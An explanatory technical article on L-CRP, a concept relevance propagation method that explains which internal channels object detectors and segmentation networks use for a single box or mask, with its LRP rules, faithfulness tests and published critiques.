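# L-CRP: concept-specific explanations for object detection and segmentation

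## Why ordinary heatmaps say little about detectors, and what concept relevance adds

L-CRP (Concept Relevance Propagation for Localization Models) is a method for explaining neural networks that locate objects in images. For a single detected box or outlined object, it identifies the internal features the network used, scores each one's contribution, and locates each in the image. Maximilian Dreyer, Reduan Achtibat, Thomas Wiegand, Wojciech Samek and Sebastian Lapuschkin, of the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) in Berlin, posted it as a preprint in November 2022 and published a revised version in 2023 at a workshop of CVPR, a computer vision conference. They wanted to know which features lead a network to a particular object, and whether those features belong to the object. A network for driving or medical screening can find the right object by relying on its usual surroundings,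 and may then fail when the surroundings change.

An object detector outputs boxes, each with four coordinates and a score for every object class. Some detectors also score whether the box contains any object. A segmentation network outputs one map of scores per class, with the same proportions as the image, and each pixel goes to the class that scores highest there. The pixels of one class form its mask. Researchers developed most explanation methods for image classifiers, which instead output a single list of class scores for the whole image.

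The detectors and segmentation networks in this work consist largely of convolutional layers. Each of these layers slides a set of small learned filters over the output of the layer below, and each filter produces a feature map, or channel. A channel's activation is the strength of its response to the image.

### Where heatmaps and activation maps fall short

The usual explanation of an image network is a heatmap, which colours each pixel by its importance for the output. This is informative for a classifier, because the label "bus" comes with no location, but a segmentation network already outputs the location. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues point out that a segmentation heatmap often resembles the mask and adds little to it. Explaining a mask in effect means explaining every pixel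 in it separately and adding up the results. Each pixel's score usually depends most on the part of the image around it, so the sum over all the bus pixels covers the bus.

For example, in their preprint, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) used a heatmap to explain how DeepLabV3+, a common segmentation network, had outlined a bus. The heatmap marked the whole bus but did not show how much the wheels, the windows or the paint had each mattered.

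Ordinary heatmaps are less redundant when a network uses something outside the object, but they still combine the contributions of all features into one relevance value for each pixel. L-CRP separates these contributions. In the L-CRP paper's opening example, a photograph of a horse and its rider at a hurdle, the network segments the horse partly by using the hurdle. L-CRP shows that one of the features behind the horse mask is a channel that responds to vertical bars, with its relevance on the hurdle.

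Checking which channels respond most strongly to the photograph takes less computation than calculating concept relevance, but it only shows which features are present, not which ones the network used to detect the horse. The network computes its activations once per image, before anyone has chosen an output to explain, so they are the same whether we are explaining the horse or the rider. In the example, some of the most active channels respond to the rider, and others may respond to things that affect no output. Activation maps are also coarse, since a channel deep in a network has far fewer grid cells than the image has pixels.

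### What earlier methods found about context

By 2022, two methods had already shown that localization networks use context. Both altered the image and recorded how the output changed.

In *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (2019), Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues kept the object visible, painted over everything else, and searched for the smallest area of the surroundings that restored the object's original class score. In street scenes, the area that mattered for a cyclist or motorcyclist (the class "rider") was mainly the bicycle. Bicycles received 22% of the context importance when the network labelled riders correctly, but 10% when it mistook them for pedestrians, in which case buildings received the largest share. In another image, a network labelled a cow on a road as a horse, but labelled it correctly once the surroundings were removed.

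*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced D-RISE, a heatmap method for detectors. It hides random parts of the image, typically in 5,000 ways, and runs the detector on each version. It then compares the position and class scores of the resulting boxes with those of the original box. A region counts as important if the boxes tend to match the original closely when that region is visible. The maps showed that ski poles contributed to the detection of skis, and taps to the detection of sinks. The tap result held on average across the dataset, whose labels do not count the tap as part of the sink.

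Unlike L-CRP, methods like D-RISE need no access to the inside of the network, so they work on proprietary systems. D-RISE can also explain an object that the detector missed. But it is slow. Petsiuk and colleagues report about 70 seconds per image for one detector and 170 for another, while L-CRP takes seconds. The more important limit is that methods like D-RISE return only regions. If the bicycle matters for detecting the rider, the map does not show whether the network used the wheels, the frame or the handlebars.

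### Passing relevance backwards

L-CRP identifies the features by tracing the network's computation backward. It builds on Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP starts from one output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then continues layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. A unit's relevance is the share of the score it receives.

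When the network processes an image, unit $i$ in one layer contributes an amount $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$ in the next, namely its activation times the weight of the connection. The contributions to $j$ add up to $z_j$. If $j$ has relevance $R_j$, LRP hands it down in the same proportions, and each lower unit adds up what it receives:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

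Suppose $j$ has relevance 6 and three inputs that contributed 3, 2 and −1, so that $z_j = 4$. The inputs receive 4.5, 3 and −1.5. Negative relevance marks evidence against the output. The three shares again add up to 6, and this holds for whole layers, because the fractions $z_{ij}/z_j$ for any one $j$ sum to one:

$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_j \Big(\sum_i \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\Big) R_j = \sum_j R_j$$

This property, conservation, means that the relevance of all the pixels together equals the score that the procedure set out to explain.

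Conservation does not guarantee that relevance is shared out correctly, so that has to be tested separately. Bach and colleagues give a rule that conserves the total but still explains the prediction poorly. It divides the score among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions, so every input gets the same sign as the prediction and none can count against it. The basic rule also becomes unstable when $z_j$ is close to zero, as happens when large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Practical variants adjust the fraction to prevent this.

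Another drawback is that every type of layer needs a suitable rule. In *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to a network that outlines floods in drone images. Some of its layers multiply a signal by a gate, a number between zero and one that controls how much of the signal passes through. They assigned all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, arguing that the gate's effect already shows in the relevance of the product. This convention is reasonable, but others would conserve the total relevance just as well.

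### Following one channel at a time

As LRP works back from the output to the pixels, it computes a relevance for every unit in every layer. Most users long treated these intermediate values as a by-product, but Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) used them in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* to rank the channels of a layer. They sum each channel's relevance over all its positions to measure its contribution to the output, then rank the channels by these sums.

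To find where a channel's contribution comes from, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) runs the backward pass again with a filter. At the chosen layer $l$ it keeps the relevance of the selected channels and sets the rest to zero:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = m_j\, \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

The factor $m_j$ equals 1 if unit $j$ of layer $l$ belongs to a selected channel and 0 otherwise. Users can select channels in several layers at once, and choosing which output to explain is the same kind of selection at the last layer. Layers without a selection pass on all their relevance. The fractions are the same as in ordinary LRP, so the filter changes only the relevance they distribute.

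The backward pass produces a concept-conditional heatmap, which shows only the relevance that flows through the chosen channel. It has the full resolution of the image even if the channel is a coarse grid. The ordinary heatmap is, in effect, many such maps overlaid, which is why it blurs the features together. L-CRP applies this procedure to detectors and segmentation networks, starting the backward pass from the class score of one box or the scores inside one mask.

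In the layer that Dreyer and colleagues examined, the two channels most relevant to the bus responded to wheels and to the yellow and black of American school buses. The colour channel is more interesting because it raises the question of how the network would handle a bus in another colour, which a reader would have had no reason to ask from the ordinary heatmap. They also explained a sheep that the detector YOLOv5 had found. The heatmap marked the head and the middle of the body. The two most relevant channels responded to bright fur and to a face seen from the front with ears sticking out on both sides.

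### Finding out what a channel responds to

A channel is identified only by a number. People chose labels such as "wheels" and "bright fur" after viewing example images, so the choice of examples affects the label. The usual method, Activation Maximization, collects the images that make the channel respond most strongly. Achtibat and colleagues object that a strong response may play no part in any prediction, which is the same problem as with the horse's rider. Their alternative, Relevance Maximization, ranks the images in a dataset by the channel's relevance to a prediction, either summed over the channel's positions or taken at the position where it is highest. It then crops each image to the part that the concept-conditional heatmap marks. According to Fraunhofer HHI, users collect the examples once per network and can then explain individual predictions as needed.

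Choosing example images by activation or by relevance can lead to different labels for a channel. One classifier recognised safes partly from a watermark on the photograph. Images that strongly activated the channels involved suggested that these channels responded to white strokes, while images chosen by relevance narrowed this to white strokes in written characters. Relevance depends on the output, so the examples vary with the class. One of the watermark channels also helped the classifier recognise pumas by their whiskers and spider webs by their threads.

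### One channel, one concept

Dreyer and colleagues treat each channel as an independent concept because this gives the finest-grained explanation. They note that the method could also work with directions, which are weighted combinations of channels. The assumption that each channel is a separate concept is convenient, but it is doubtful that networks store features this way. The CRP paper says that one can generally assume "concepts are encoded by sets of filters". The puma's whiskers show the opposite case, in which a single channel serves what most people would call several concepts.

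Achtibat and colleagues examined a group of channels in a classifier that all responded to buttons and keys. The channels seemed interchangeable based on activation alone, but their relevance differed. For the class "remote control", two channels for round buttons counted in favour and a channel for keyboard layouts counted against, while for "laptop computer" the signs were nearly reversed. This gives some support for keeping channels separate, since merging them would have hidden a difference in how the network uses them. It also confirms that what a person would call a "button" is spread over several channels.

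Petsiuk and colleagues had earlier questioned whether each feature map in a detector corresponds to a concept. Their evidence came from Grad-CAM, a heatmap method that weights feature maps by their importance for a class. When it should have explained a single box from the detector YOLOv3, it highlighted all objects of similar classes. This failure occurred in maps at the end of the network, each of which holds many detections at once, so it does not show that channels further inside lack a meaning. Still, it leaves the assumption that each channel corresponds to a concept without direct support in detectors. An L-CRP score measures the contribution of one channel, so when several channels share a concept, no single score gives the concept's importance. CRP can select several channels together, but someone must first work out which ones belong together.

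## How L-CRP explains one box or one mask

An L-CRP explanation begins with an ordinary forward pass of the image through the network. The software stores the activations because the contributions $z_{ij}$ depend on them. The user then chooses a target, which is one box and one class for a detector, or one class or part of that class's mask for a segmentation network. The user also picks the layer whose channels will serve as the concepts.

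### Starting values at the output

The backward pass needs a starting relevance for every output of the network. For a detector, Dreyer and colleagues use the class score of the chosen box and set everything else to zero. If $f_{(b,c)}$ is the score of box $b$ for class $c$, the starting values for box $k$ and class $y$ are

$$R_{(b,c)} = \begin{cases} f_{(b,c)} & \text{if } b = k \text{ and } c = y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

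The scores are logits, the raw numbers that a network computes before converting them into probabilities. Since the box's four coordinates also start at zero, L-CRP explains why the network classified the contents of the box as a sheep, but not why it placed the edges where it did. Explaining why a box is too wide would require starting from a coordinate, which the published method does not cover.

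For a segmentation network, the starting values come from the pixels that the chosen class won:

$$R_{(p,q,c)} = \begin{cases} f_{(p,q,c)} & \text{if } c = y \text{ and } y \text{ has the highest score at pixel } (p,q) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In an invented image of three pixels, "horse" has the highest logit at the first two, with values of 4 and 3. At the third, its logit is 2, but "person" has a higher one, so the starting values for "horse" are (4, 3, 0).

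The preprint used ones instead of logits as the starting relevance, which would give (1, 1, 0) here. Every pixel in the mask then counts equally, and the total relevance is the number of pixels in the mask. With logits, the first pixel supplies 4/7 of the relevance instead of half, and the total of 7 is the sum of the scores being explained.

Starting from logits also keeps uncertain pixels from having too much influence. Under the basic LRP rule, the last layer passes back $z_{ij}/z_j$ times the starting value. If that value is the logit $z_j$ itself, the fraction cancels and leaves the contribution $z_{ij}$. If it is 1, the contributions at a pixel labeled "horse" with a logit of only 0.1 are multiplied by ten. However, the highest logit at a pixel can still be negative, in which case the pixel starts with negative relevance although it belongs to the mask.

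The choice of starting value matters much less for a single box, because LRP passes relevance on in fixed proportions. Doubling the starting value doubles every later value and leaves the ranking of the channels unchanged.

The same zeros can limit an explanation to part of a mask. In one image of a bus, Dreyer and colleagues set the starting values to zero everywhere except on the wheels. The resulting heatmap explains why the network labelled those pixels "bus", and some of the evidence may lie outside the wheels. Achtibat and colleagues start from the whole class score and restrict the explanation later, by adding up each channel's relevance within one region of the image. This shows which channels used that region, and it is how they found the watermark channels in their classifier.

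### From channel scores to heatmaps

After the first backward pass, L-CRP ranks the channels of the chosen layer as CRP does, by their relevance summed over all positions:

$$R_c = \sum_{p,q} R_{(p,q,c)}$$

As a second invented example, suppose a box has a class score of 6, and the three channels of a layer receive relevances of 3, 2 and 1. To find where the second channel's relevance comes from, L-CRP repeats the backward pass from 6, but sets the relevance of the other two channels to zero at this layer. The layers below then distribute the remaining 2, so the concept-conditional heatmap sums to 2. The heatmaps for the first and third channels sum to 3 and 1, and adding all three pixel by pixel gives the ordinary heatmap, which sums to 6.

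In real networks, the relevance scores of a layer's channels need not add up to the score of the box. Many layers add a constant, called a bias, which absorbs some of the relevance. Many networks also have shortcuts that carry information around a layer, and the relevance that flows back along a shortcut never reaches that layer's channels. The scores still rank the channels within the layer.

Finally, L-CRP shows example images for each top channel. It selects them using Relevance Maximization, which requires a pass over the whole dataset before L-CRP can show the first explanation. Dreyer and colleagues released code that includes this preprocessing step and precomputed results for the networks they supply.

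Users can also trace a channel's relevance to lower layers. Achtibat and colleagues do this by adding up the relevance that the channel passes to each channel in the layer below. With a wheel channel, a user could see which simpler features it depended on.

### Four rules for dividing relevance

The results depend on how each layer divides its relevance. L-CRP uses four rules for this. The table applies them to the earlier example, a unit with relevance 6 whose inputs contributed 3, 2 and −1. Here $z_{ij}^+$ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and $n$ is the number of inputs. The last column follows the preprint's appendix.

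| Rule | Fraction of $R_j$ that input $i$ receives | Shares in the example | Where L-CRP uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | $\dfrac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}$ | 4.5, 3, −1.5 | Isolated normalization layers in YOLOv6 |
| Gamma | $\dfrac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+}{z_j + \gamma \sum_i z_{ij}^+}$ | about 4.29, 2.86, −1.14 | Example heatmaps for YOLOv6 |
| Z-plus | $\dfrac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_i z_{ij}^+}$ | 3.6, 2.4, 0 | Convolutional layers in general |
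| Flat | $\dfrac{1}{n}$ | 2, 2, 2 | First convolutional layer of every network |

The epsilon rule adds a small constant, typically one millionth, to the basic rule to prevent division by zero. This constant is too small to help much when large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The inputs then receive large shares of opposite sign, and over many layers the heatmap becomes noisy.

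The gamma rule reduces the noise by giving positive contributions extra weight. The example uses the usual setting, $\gamma = 0.25$. When $z_j$ is negative, extra positive weight could bring the denominator close to zero, so Dreyer and colleagues give the extra weight to the negative contributions for those units.

As $\gamma$ grows, the gamma rule turns into the z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions. Z-plus gives the cleanest heatmaps, although epsilon usually does better in tests of faithfulness. If every layer uses z-plus and the starting values are positive, no channel can have negative relevance, so the explanation cannot show features that counted against the object.

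The flat rule deals with a problem specific to pixels. Under the epsilon rule, a pixel's contribution is its value times a weight, so a pixel with value zero receives no relevance. Which colour has the value zero depends only on how the programmer scaled the image. The flat rule avoids this by ignoring pixel values and spreading relevance evenly over the small window that each filter covers, though the result is slightly less sharp. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026), a study of networks that recognise individual animals, solves the same problem by measuring each pixel against the image's average colour, so black pixels can also receive relevance.

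### Preparing the network

Before applying these rules, Dreyer and colleagues canonize the network by rearranging parts of it. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) describes canonization as replacing a network $f$ with a network $g$ that computes the same function but lacks the components that cause problems for LRP.

The main such component is batch normalization, which rescales each channel using averages collected during training. In a finished network it turns the output $z_j$ of the preceding convolution into

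$$s_j\,\frac{z_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j} + t_j$$

where all four constants are fixed. Multiplying the convolution's weights by $s_j/\sigma_j$ and adjusting its bias has exactly the same effect, so the separate layer can go.

The layers are merged because LRP's results depend on where one layer ends and the next begins. If $s_j$ is negative, an input that raises the convolution's output lowers the normalized output. The z-plus rule would then keep the inputs that lowered the channel's normalized output and drop those that raised it if it were applied to the convolution alone. After the merger, each contribution has the right sign.

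Zennit, the library behind L-CRP's code and the subject of *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021), performs this merger automatically. It computes LRP quickly by modifying the gradient calculation built into deep-learning software. However, DeepLabV3+ and both YOLO detectors contain blocks that process a signal along several paths and add the results. An ordinary gradient calculation sends the full signal back along every path, which would count the relevance more than once. Dreyer and colleagues therefore insert a separate module for the addition and divide the relevance among the branches in proportion to what each contributed to the sum.

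In YOLOv6, all the parallel operations in the first block can also be merged into a single convolution. Some normalization layers elsewhere in the model have no neighbouring convolution to merge with, so they get the epsilon rule.

Each architecture needs its own preparation of this kind. The method requires no retraining, but users must know the network's structure in detail before they apply it.

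### The networks and two explanations

Dreyer and colleagues apply L-CRP to two segmentation networks and two detectors. UNet segments street scenes from CityScapes, and DeepLabV3+ segments everyday photographs from Pascal VOC 2012. The detectors are YOLOv5m (medium) and YOLOv6s (small), both trained on COCO 2017, a larger collection of everyday scenes. The code release also includes SSD, an older detector trained on COCO 2014, but the paper reports no results for it.

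The UNet is fairly weak, so a faithful explanation of its output will often explain a mistake. According to the preprint, it labelled 74.7% of pixels correctly, but its masks overlapped the true ones by only 35.1% on average (the shared area divided by the combined area).

The preprint's sheep example applies the procedure to a detector. The backward pass started from the "sheep" logit of one YOLOv5 box. In a deep convolutional layer, channels 450 (bright fur) and 173 (a face with protruding ears) ranked highest. The ordinary heatmap marked roughly the right places, but only the example images suggested that texture mattered on the body and shape on the head.

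For the school bus, the backward pass started from all the pixels DeepLabV3+ had labelled "bus". The channels for wheels (1254) and for yellow and black (599) ranked highest among the 2,048 in a late layer. Both examples depend on the choice of layer, since another layer would have different features. They were also chosen as illustrations, so they do not show how often the top channels have such clear labels.

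### Run time

Dreyer and colleagues estimate that each explanation takes seconds, based on the CRP paper, which dealt with classifiers. For classifiers, a concept-conditional heatmap took about as long as one backward pass, and a full overview of the concepts behind a prediction took seconds.

L-CRP's speed advantage over D-RISE is smaller for images with many objects. D-RISE uses the same 5,000 runs of the detector to explain every object in an image, so the one to three minutes that Petsiuk and colleagues report cover all of them. L-CRP needs one backward pass per object and another for each channel it displays. Ten objects with five channels each therefore take 60 passes, which is still far fewer than 5,000 runs. L-CRP also needs a one-off search for example images, which D-RISE does not.

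### What a transformer detector would require

All the networks above are convolutional, but many newer detectors are transformers. A detection transformer starts with a fixed set of object queries, each a list of numbers that can turn into one detection. In a step called cross-attention, each query compares itself with the features at every position in the image and takes a weighted average of them. Choosing a target would be easy, since each box belongs to one query and the backward pass could start from that query's class logit. The difficulty is in passing the relevance back through attention, which computes

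$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

Here $Q$ comes from the queries, $K$ and $V$ come from the image features, $d$ is a scaling constant, and the softmax turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. The basic LRP rule assumes fixed weights, but the weights in $A$ change with the image.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules for these operations. For the product $AV$, they divide the relevance equally between the two factors. Layer normalization, the transformer's counterpart to batch normalization, passes its relevance on unchanged. For a softmax with inputs $x_i$, outputs $s_i$ and incoming relevance $R'_i$, the rule is

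$$R_i = x_i\Big(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j\Big)$$

AttnLRP's rules were tested on language models and on transformers that classify images. On one image classifier, AttnLRP reached a faithfulness score of 6.19, compared with 2.53 for an earlier variant that sends no relevance through the softmax. Adding the gamma rule to the earlier variant raised its score to 6.06, so that rule accounts for most of the difference.

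AttnLRP also assigns relevance to single neurons, which could serve as concepts instead of channels. In a language model, Achtibat and colleagues switched off a neuron associated with cold and amplified one associated with sweets. The model then placed ice bears in a candy store instead of the Arctic.

Later work disputes some of these rules. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that AttnLRP's treatment of products can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* uses AttnLRP's software on an image transformer but treats $Q$ and $K$ as constants, because this conserved relevance substantially better than the full rule. *Revisiting LRP* finds that existing methods violate conservation because they ignore positional encoding, the information about where each part of the input lies. That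 omission could matter more for detectors than for classifiers, since a detector must locate objects as well as name them.

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published application of L-CRP or AttnLRP to a detection transformer. The nearest work is *EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026), which explains single detections by combining the cross-attention weights of the matching query across several layers. This needs no backward pass and also works for detectors whose queries attend to only a few sampled points. For those detectors, LRP would also have to account for the choice of points. But EIVE produces a heatmap without concepts, and Achtibat and colleagues object that attention weights, like activations, are not specific to a class.

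## Do the concept scores reflect what the network uses?

Conservation alone does not ensure that relevance goes to the right channels, so Dreyer and colleagues tested the concept scores by switching channels off. If a channel contributed to the detection of a sheep, switching it off should lower the sheep's score.

### Concept flipping and insertion

Concept flipping starts from one prediction and one layer. Dreyer and colleagues rank the layer's channels by relevance and set them to zero, most relevant first, until the whole layer is zero. They rerun the network along the way to see how the output changes. The output is the class logit of the chosen box for a detector, and the average logit over the mask for a segmentation network. If the ranking is faithful, the output drops steeply at the start, which leaves a large area over the curve.

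Concept insertion is the reverse. Every channel starts at zero, and the most relevant ones get their original activations back first. A faithful ranking produces a steep rise and a large area under the curve.

For each network, the researchers ran both tests on 100 randomly chosen predictions in about 20 layers and averaged the areas. According to the preprint, the results vary strongly between layers because shortcuts let information bypass some layers.

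The table gives the published flipping scores, where higher is better. The percentage in each cell is the share of a layer's channels needed to cover 80% of the attribution, where lower is better. Scores are comparable only within a column, because each network's logits are on a different scale.

| Ranking method | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, epsilon rule | 4.54 (27%) | 3.25 (38%) | 2.43 (35%) | 1.42 (23%) |
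| LRP, gamma rule | 4.51 (22%) | 2.78 (34%) | 2.07 (41%) | 1.34 (18%) |
| LRP, z-plus rule | 4.24 (27%) | 2.52 (43%) | 1.89 (52%) | 1.23 (22%) |
| Grad-CAM | 4.41 (27%) | 3.79 (28%) | 1.81 (25%) | 1.11 (14%) |
| Activation | 2.83 (61%) | 2.10 (63%) | 1.49 (68%) | 0.82 (46%) |

Activation scores lowest on every network. The epsilon rule scores 55 to 73% higher than activation in flipping and 25 to 54% higher in insertion. These results are good evidence for L-CRP's central claim that relevance identifies the channels the network uses for a particular object better than activation does.

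The differences between the relevance methods are less consistent. Epsilon leads in flipping on three networks, but its lead over gamma on the UNet is only 0.03, which is weak evidence with 100 predictions. In insertion on YOLOv6, gamma scores 1.72 and epsilon 1.42. Dreyer and colleagues explain that epsilon follows the network's local sensitivity and so often causes the steepest drop at first. Gamma and z-plus filter out noise and often do better once many channels are off.

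### Is the gamma rule a good compromise?

A faithful explanation can still be too complicated to use, so Dreyer and colleagues also measured complexity in two ways. One measure, shown in the table, is the percentage of a layer's channels needed to cover 80% of the attribution. If a layer had four channels carrying 50, 30, 15 and 5% of the attribution, a user would need the first two, or half the layer.

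The other measure is how much the scores vary between predictions of the same class. They scale the scores of each prediction so that their absolute values sum to one, take each channel's standard deviation across predictions, and average over the channels:

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{c}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_s-1}\sum_{i}\big(R_c(x_i)-\bar R_c\big)^2}$$

Here $R_c(x_i)$ is the scaled score of channel $c$ for prediction $i$, $\bar R_c$ is its mean, and $n_c$ and $n_s$ are the numbers of channels and predictions. The final value is the average of $\sigma$ over all classes. Dreyer and colleagues treat high variation as a sign of noise.

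L-CRP concludes that gamma is a good compromise between faithfulness and complexity in most experiments. The case for gamma is strongest on the two detectors, where it is more faithful than Grad-CAM and varies about half as much (0.48 against 0.89 on YOLOv5, and 0.57 against 0.96 on YOLOv6). But Grad-CAM needs the fewest channels on every network except the UNet. It is also clearly the most faithful method on DeepLabV3+, where gamma's only advantage over it is lower variation.

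That advantage may not be worth much. Activation varies the least and is also the least faithful, because it registers the features that usually accompany a class whether or not the network uses them. Some variation is also genuine. A network may well use different channels for a sheep seen from the front and one seen from behind, and an accurate explanation should show that difference.

Even at gamma's 18%, a user would have to study about 92 channels in a layer of 512. The published examples show only a few, so a typical L-CRP figure covers a limited part of the attribution.

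### What setting a channel to zero can show

Flipping intervenes in the network itself, so it provides causal evidence that the top channels affect the output. But it tests only the order of the channels, not whether a channel with twice the relevance matters twice as much, whether the heatmap lies in the right place, or whether people have named the channel correctly.

Zero is also an arbitrary replacement value. A channel that is nearly always active may never be at zero in normal use, so zeroing it may affect the output by putting the network in an unfamiliar state as well as by removing the feature. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, notes that zeroing usually takes a network outside its normal range unless it was trained with layers randomly skipped. It describes substituting activations from another input as more principled. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026)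 likewise finds no reason to treat zero as neutral and repeats its main experiments with average activations.

However, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing channels did significantly less damage than setting them to their means in convolutional networks that classify small images. The choice of replacement can therefore change the results, and it is unclear which value suits a detector best.

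Zeroing may also favour some of the methods under comparison. To a first approximation, setting channel $c$ to zero lowers the output $f$ by

$$\sum_{p} a_{p,c}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{p,c}}$$

where $a_{p,c}$ is the channel's activation at position $p$. The basic LRP rule, which epsilon closely follows, computes exactly this product in networks built from linear layers, max-pooling and ReLU (a function that replaces negative values with zero). Epsilon's strong start in flipping is thus partly built into the test. With a different replacement value, the best ranking could be different.

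### Do z-plus heatmaps depend on the chosen output?

Dreyer and colleagues use the z-plus rule for most of their heatmaps and for measuring reliance on the background, so it matters more than a reader would guess from its scores in the table. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf argue in *When Explanations Lie* (2020) that heatmaps made with this rule hardly depend on the output they are supposed to explain.

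Their argument starts from the fact that z-plus ignores negative contributions. Passing relevance through a layer then amounts to multiplying it by a matrix without negative entries. Suppose, for example, that two outputs each pass 60% of their relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to its neighbour, and that every lower layer does the same. The relevance develops as follows:

| Layers passed | Starting from output A | Starting from output B |
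|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

After three layers, the two explanations are almost identical. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, $C = c\,\gamma^\top$. For any starting relevance $v$,

$$Cv = (\gamma^\top v)\,c$$

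The pattern $c$ is always the same and only its overall strength changes, which disappears when software rescales the heatmap for display.

The test used 200 images per network and image classifiers that included VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Explaining a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one left the z-plus heatmaps almost unchanged, with a structural similarity close to 1. Methods without this problem scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The basic LRP rule passed because its negative contributions prevent the convergence. The test did not include the gamma rule, which keeps some negative contributions. A related rule that also keeps some of them still converged, so gamma may converge too.

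If the same holds for detectors, L-CRP heatmaps are "object-specific" only in a limited sense. Two sheep at opposite ends of a field would get different heatmaps simply because the backward pass starts in different places. The boxes of a horse and its rider overlap, so their heatmaps might look alike even if the network relied on different evidence for each. Concept-conditional heatmaps could have the same problem, because relevance from different channels at the same position may converge as it propagates back to the pixels.

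The effect may be weaker in detectors, because Sixt and colleagues found that convergence is slower in convolutional layers than in fully connected layers and can remain confined to one location. But convergence was still considerable in ResNet-50, which is mostly convolutional. They also list a 2019 paper by Tsunakawa and colleagues, about a single-shot object detector, among earlier works that reported insensitivity to the class.

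Z-plus scores 20 to 50% higher than activation in the flipping experiments, so its channel rankings contain useful information that activation lacks. This does not settle whether the concept scores reflect what the network uses. Comparing explanations of two classes for the same box would be a simple and more direct test, but the flipping experiments do not include it.

### Two responses to the objection

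Sixt and colleagues also used a randomization test, which replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, starting from the output. The predictions become meaningless, so a good explanation should change too, but the z-plus heatmaps stayed much the same. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticize this test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Two of those colleagues, Lapuschkin and Samek, also developed L-CRP.

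They show that noise scores well on the test, since a heatmap of random dots changes completely every time. They also prove that strongly active features are likely to keep a strong influence after the layers above them are randomized, so a faithful explanation should stay partly the same. When they blurred the image regions that each method ranked highest, several LRP variants clearly outperformed gradient methods that do well under randomization. They accept the test as a pass-or-fail check but not as a way to rank methods.

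This is a convincing criticism of randomization tests, but it doesn't answer the other half of the objection, which involves explaining a different class without changing the network's weights. The defence is also somewhat awkward for L-CRP, since if heatmaps persist because they follow strong activations, they are closer to activation maps than the case for relevance would suggest.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers a different explanation. Dropping negative terms makes the backward signal at each layer resemble that layer's activations, and over many layers the signal comes to resemble the input image. Zheng, Sang and Xu argue that a z-plus heatmap shows which information from the image the network used, but that its values are not importance scores.

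They used VGG-16 to test their account against the two earlier ones. If convergence were the whole explanation, deleting most of the weights in the upper layers should leave the heatmaps intact, but much of their content disappeared. This evidence is limited because such drastic deletion may violate the conditions of the convergence proof. If strong activations were responsible, heatmaps started from the weakest 10% of active units should look different from those started from the strongest 10%, but in the higher layers they looked nearly the same.

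These experiments also used only classifiers. If the account applies to detectors, an L-CRP heatmap could still show where a feature lies, but comparing how much relevance different regions receive would be less reliable.

### A test on flood images

Heydari and colleagues repeated concept flipping and insertion on new networks and new data, drone photographs of flooding in Germany's Ahr valley. Their study comes from the same institute as L-CRP and shares Lapuschkin as a co-author, so it is not an independent replication.

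PIDNet, a small segmentation network with separate branches for detail, context and boundaries, outlined the floods and labelled 91% of pixels correctly. YOLOv6s6, a larger relative of the YOLOv6 model above, detected cars and people. It was much less accurate, so Heydari and colleagues examined only cars, the class it detected better. Its F1 score for cars, which accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, was 0.57 out of 1.

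The flipping results do little to test the rule that gives all of a gated layer's relevance to the signal. Heydari and colleagues adopted this rule from work on recurrent networks. For PIDNet, the flipping results cover only the last four convolutional layers, after the branches have merged, because it is unclear how to compare channels in parallel branches. For the detector, they cover every eighth layer.

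Across 100 validation samples, epsilon, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM did best, while activation was only slightly better than a random order. Relevance therefore outperforms activation beyond the original four networks too. Heydari and colleagues add that z-plus does better in other evaluations, which test whether relevance falls on the object or on a known correct region. But testing whether relevance falls on the object is a questionable way to judge L-CRP, because an accurate explanation of a network that relies on the background would score poorly.

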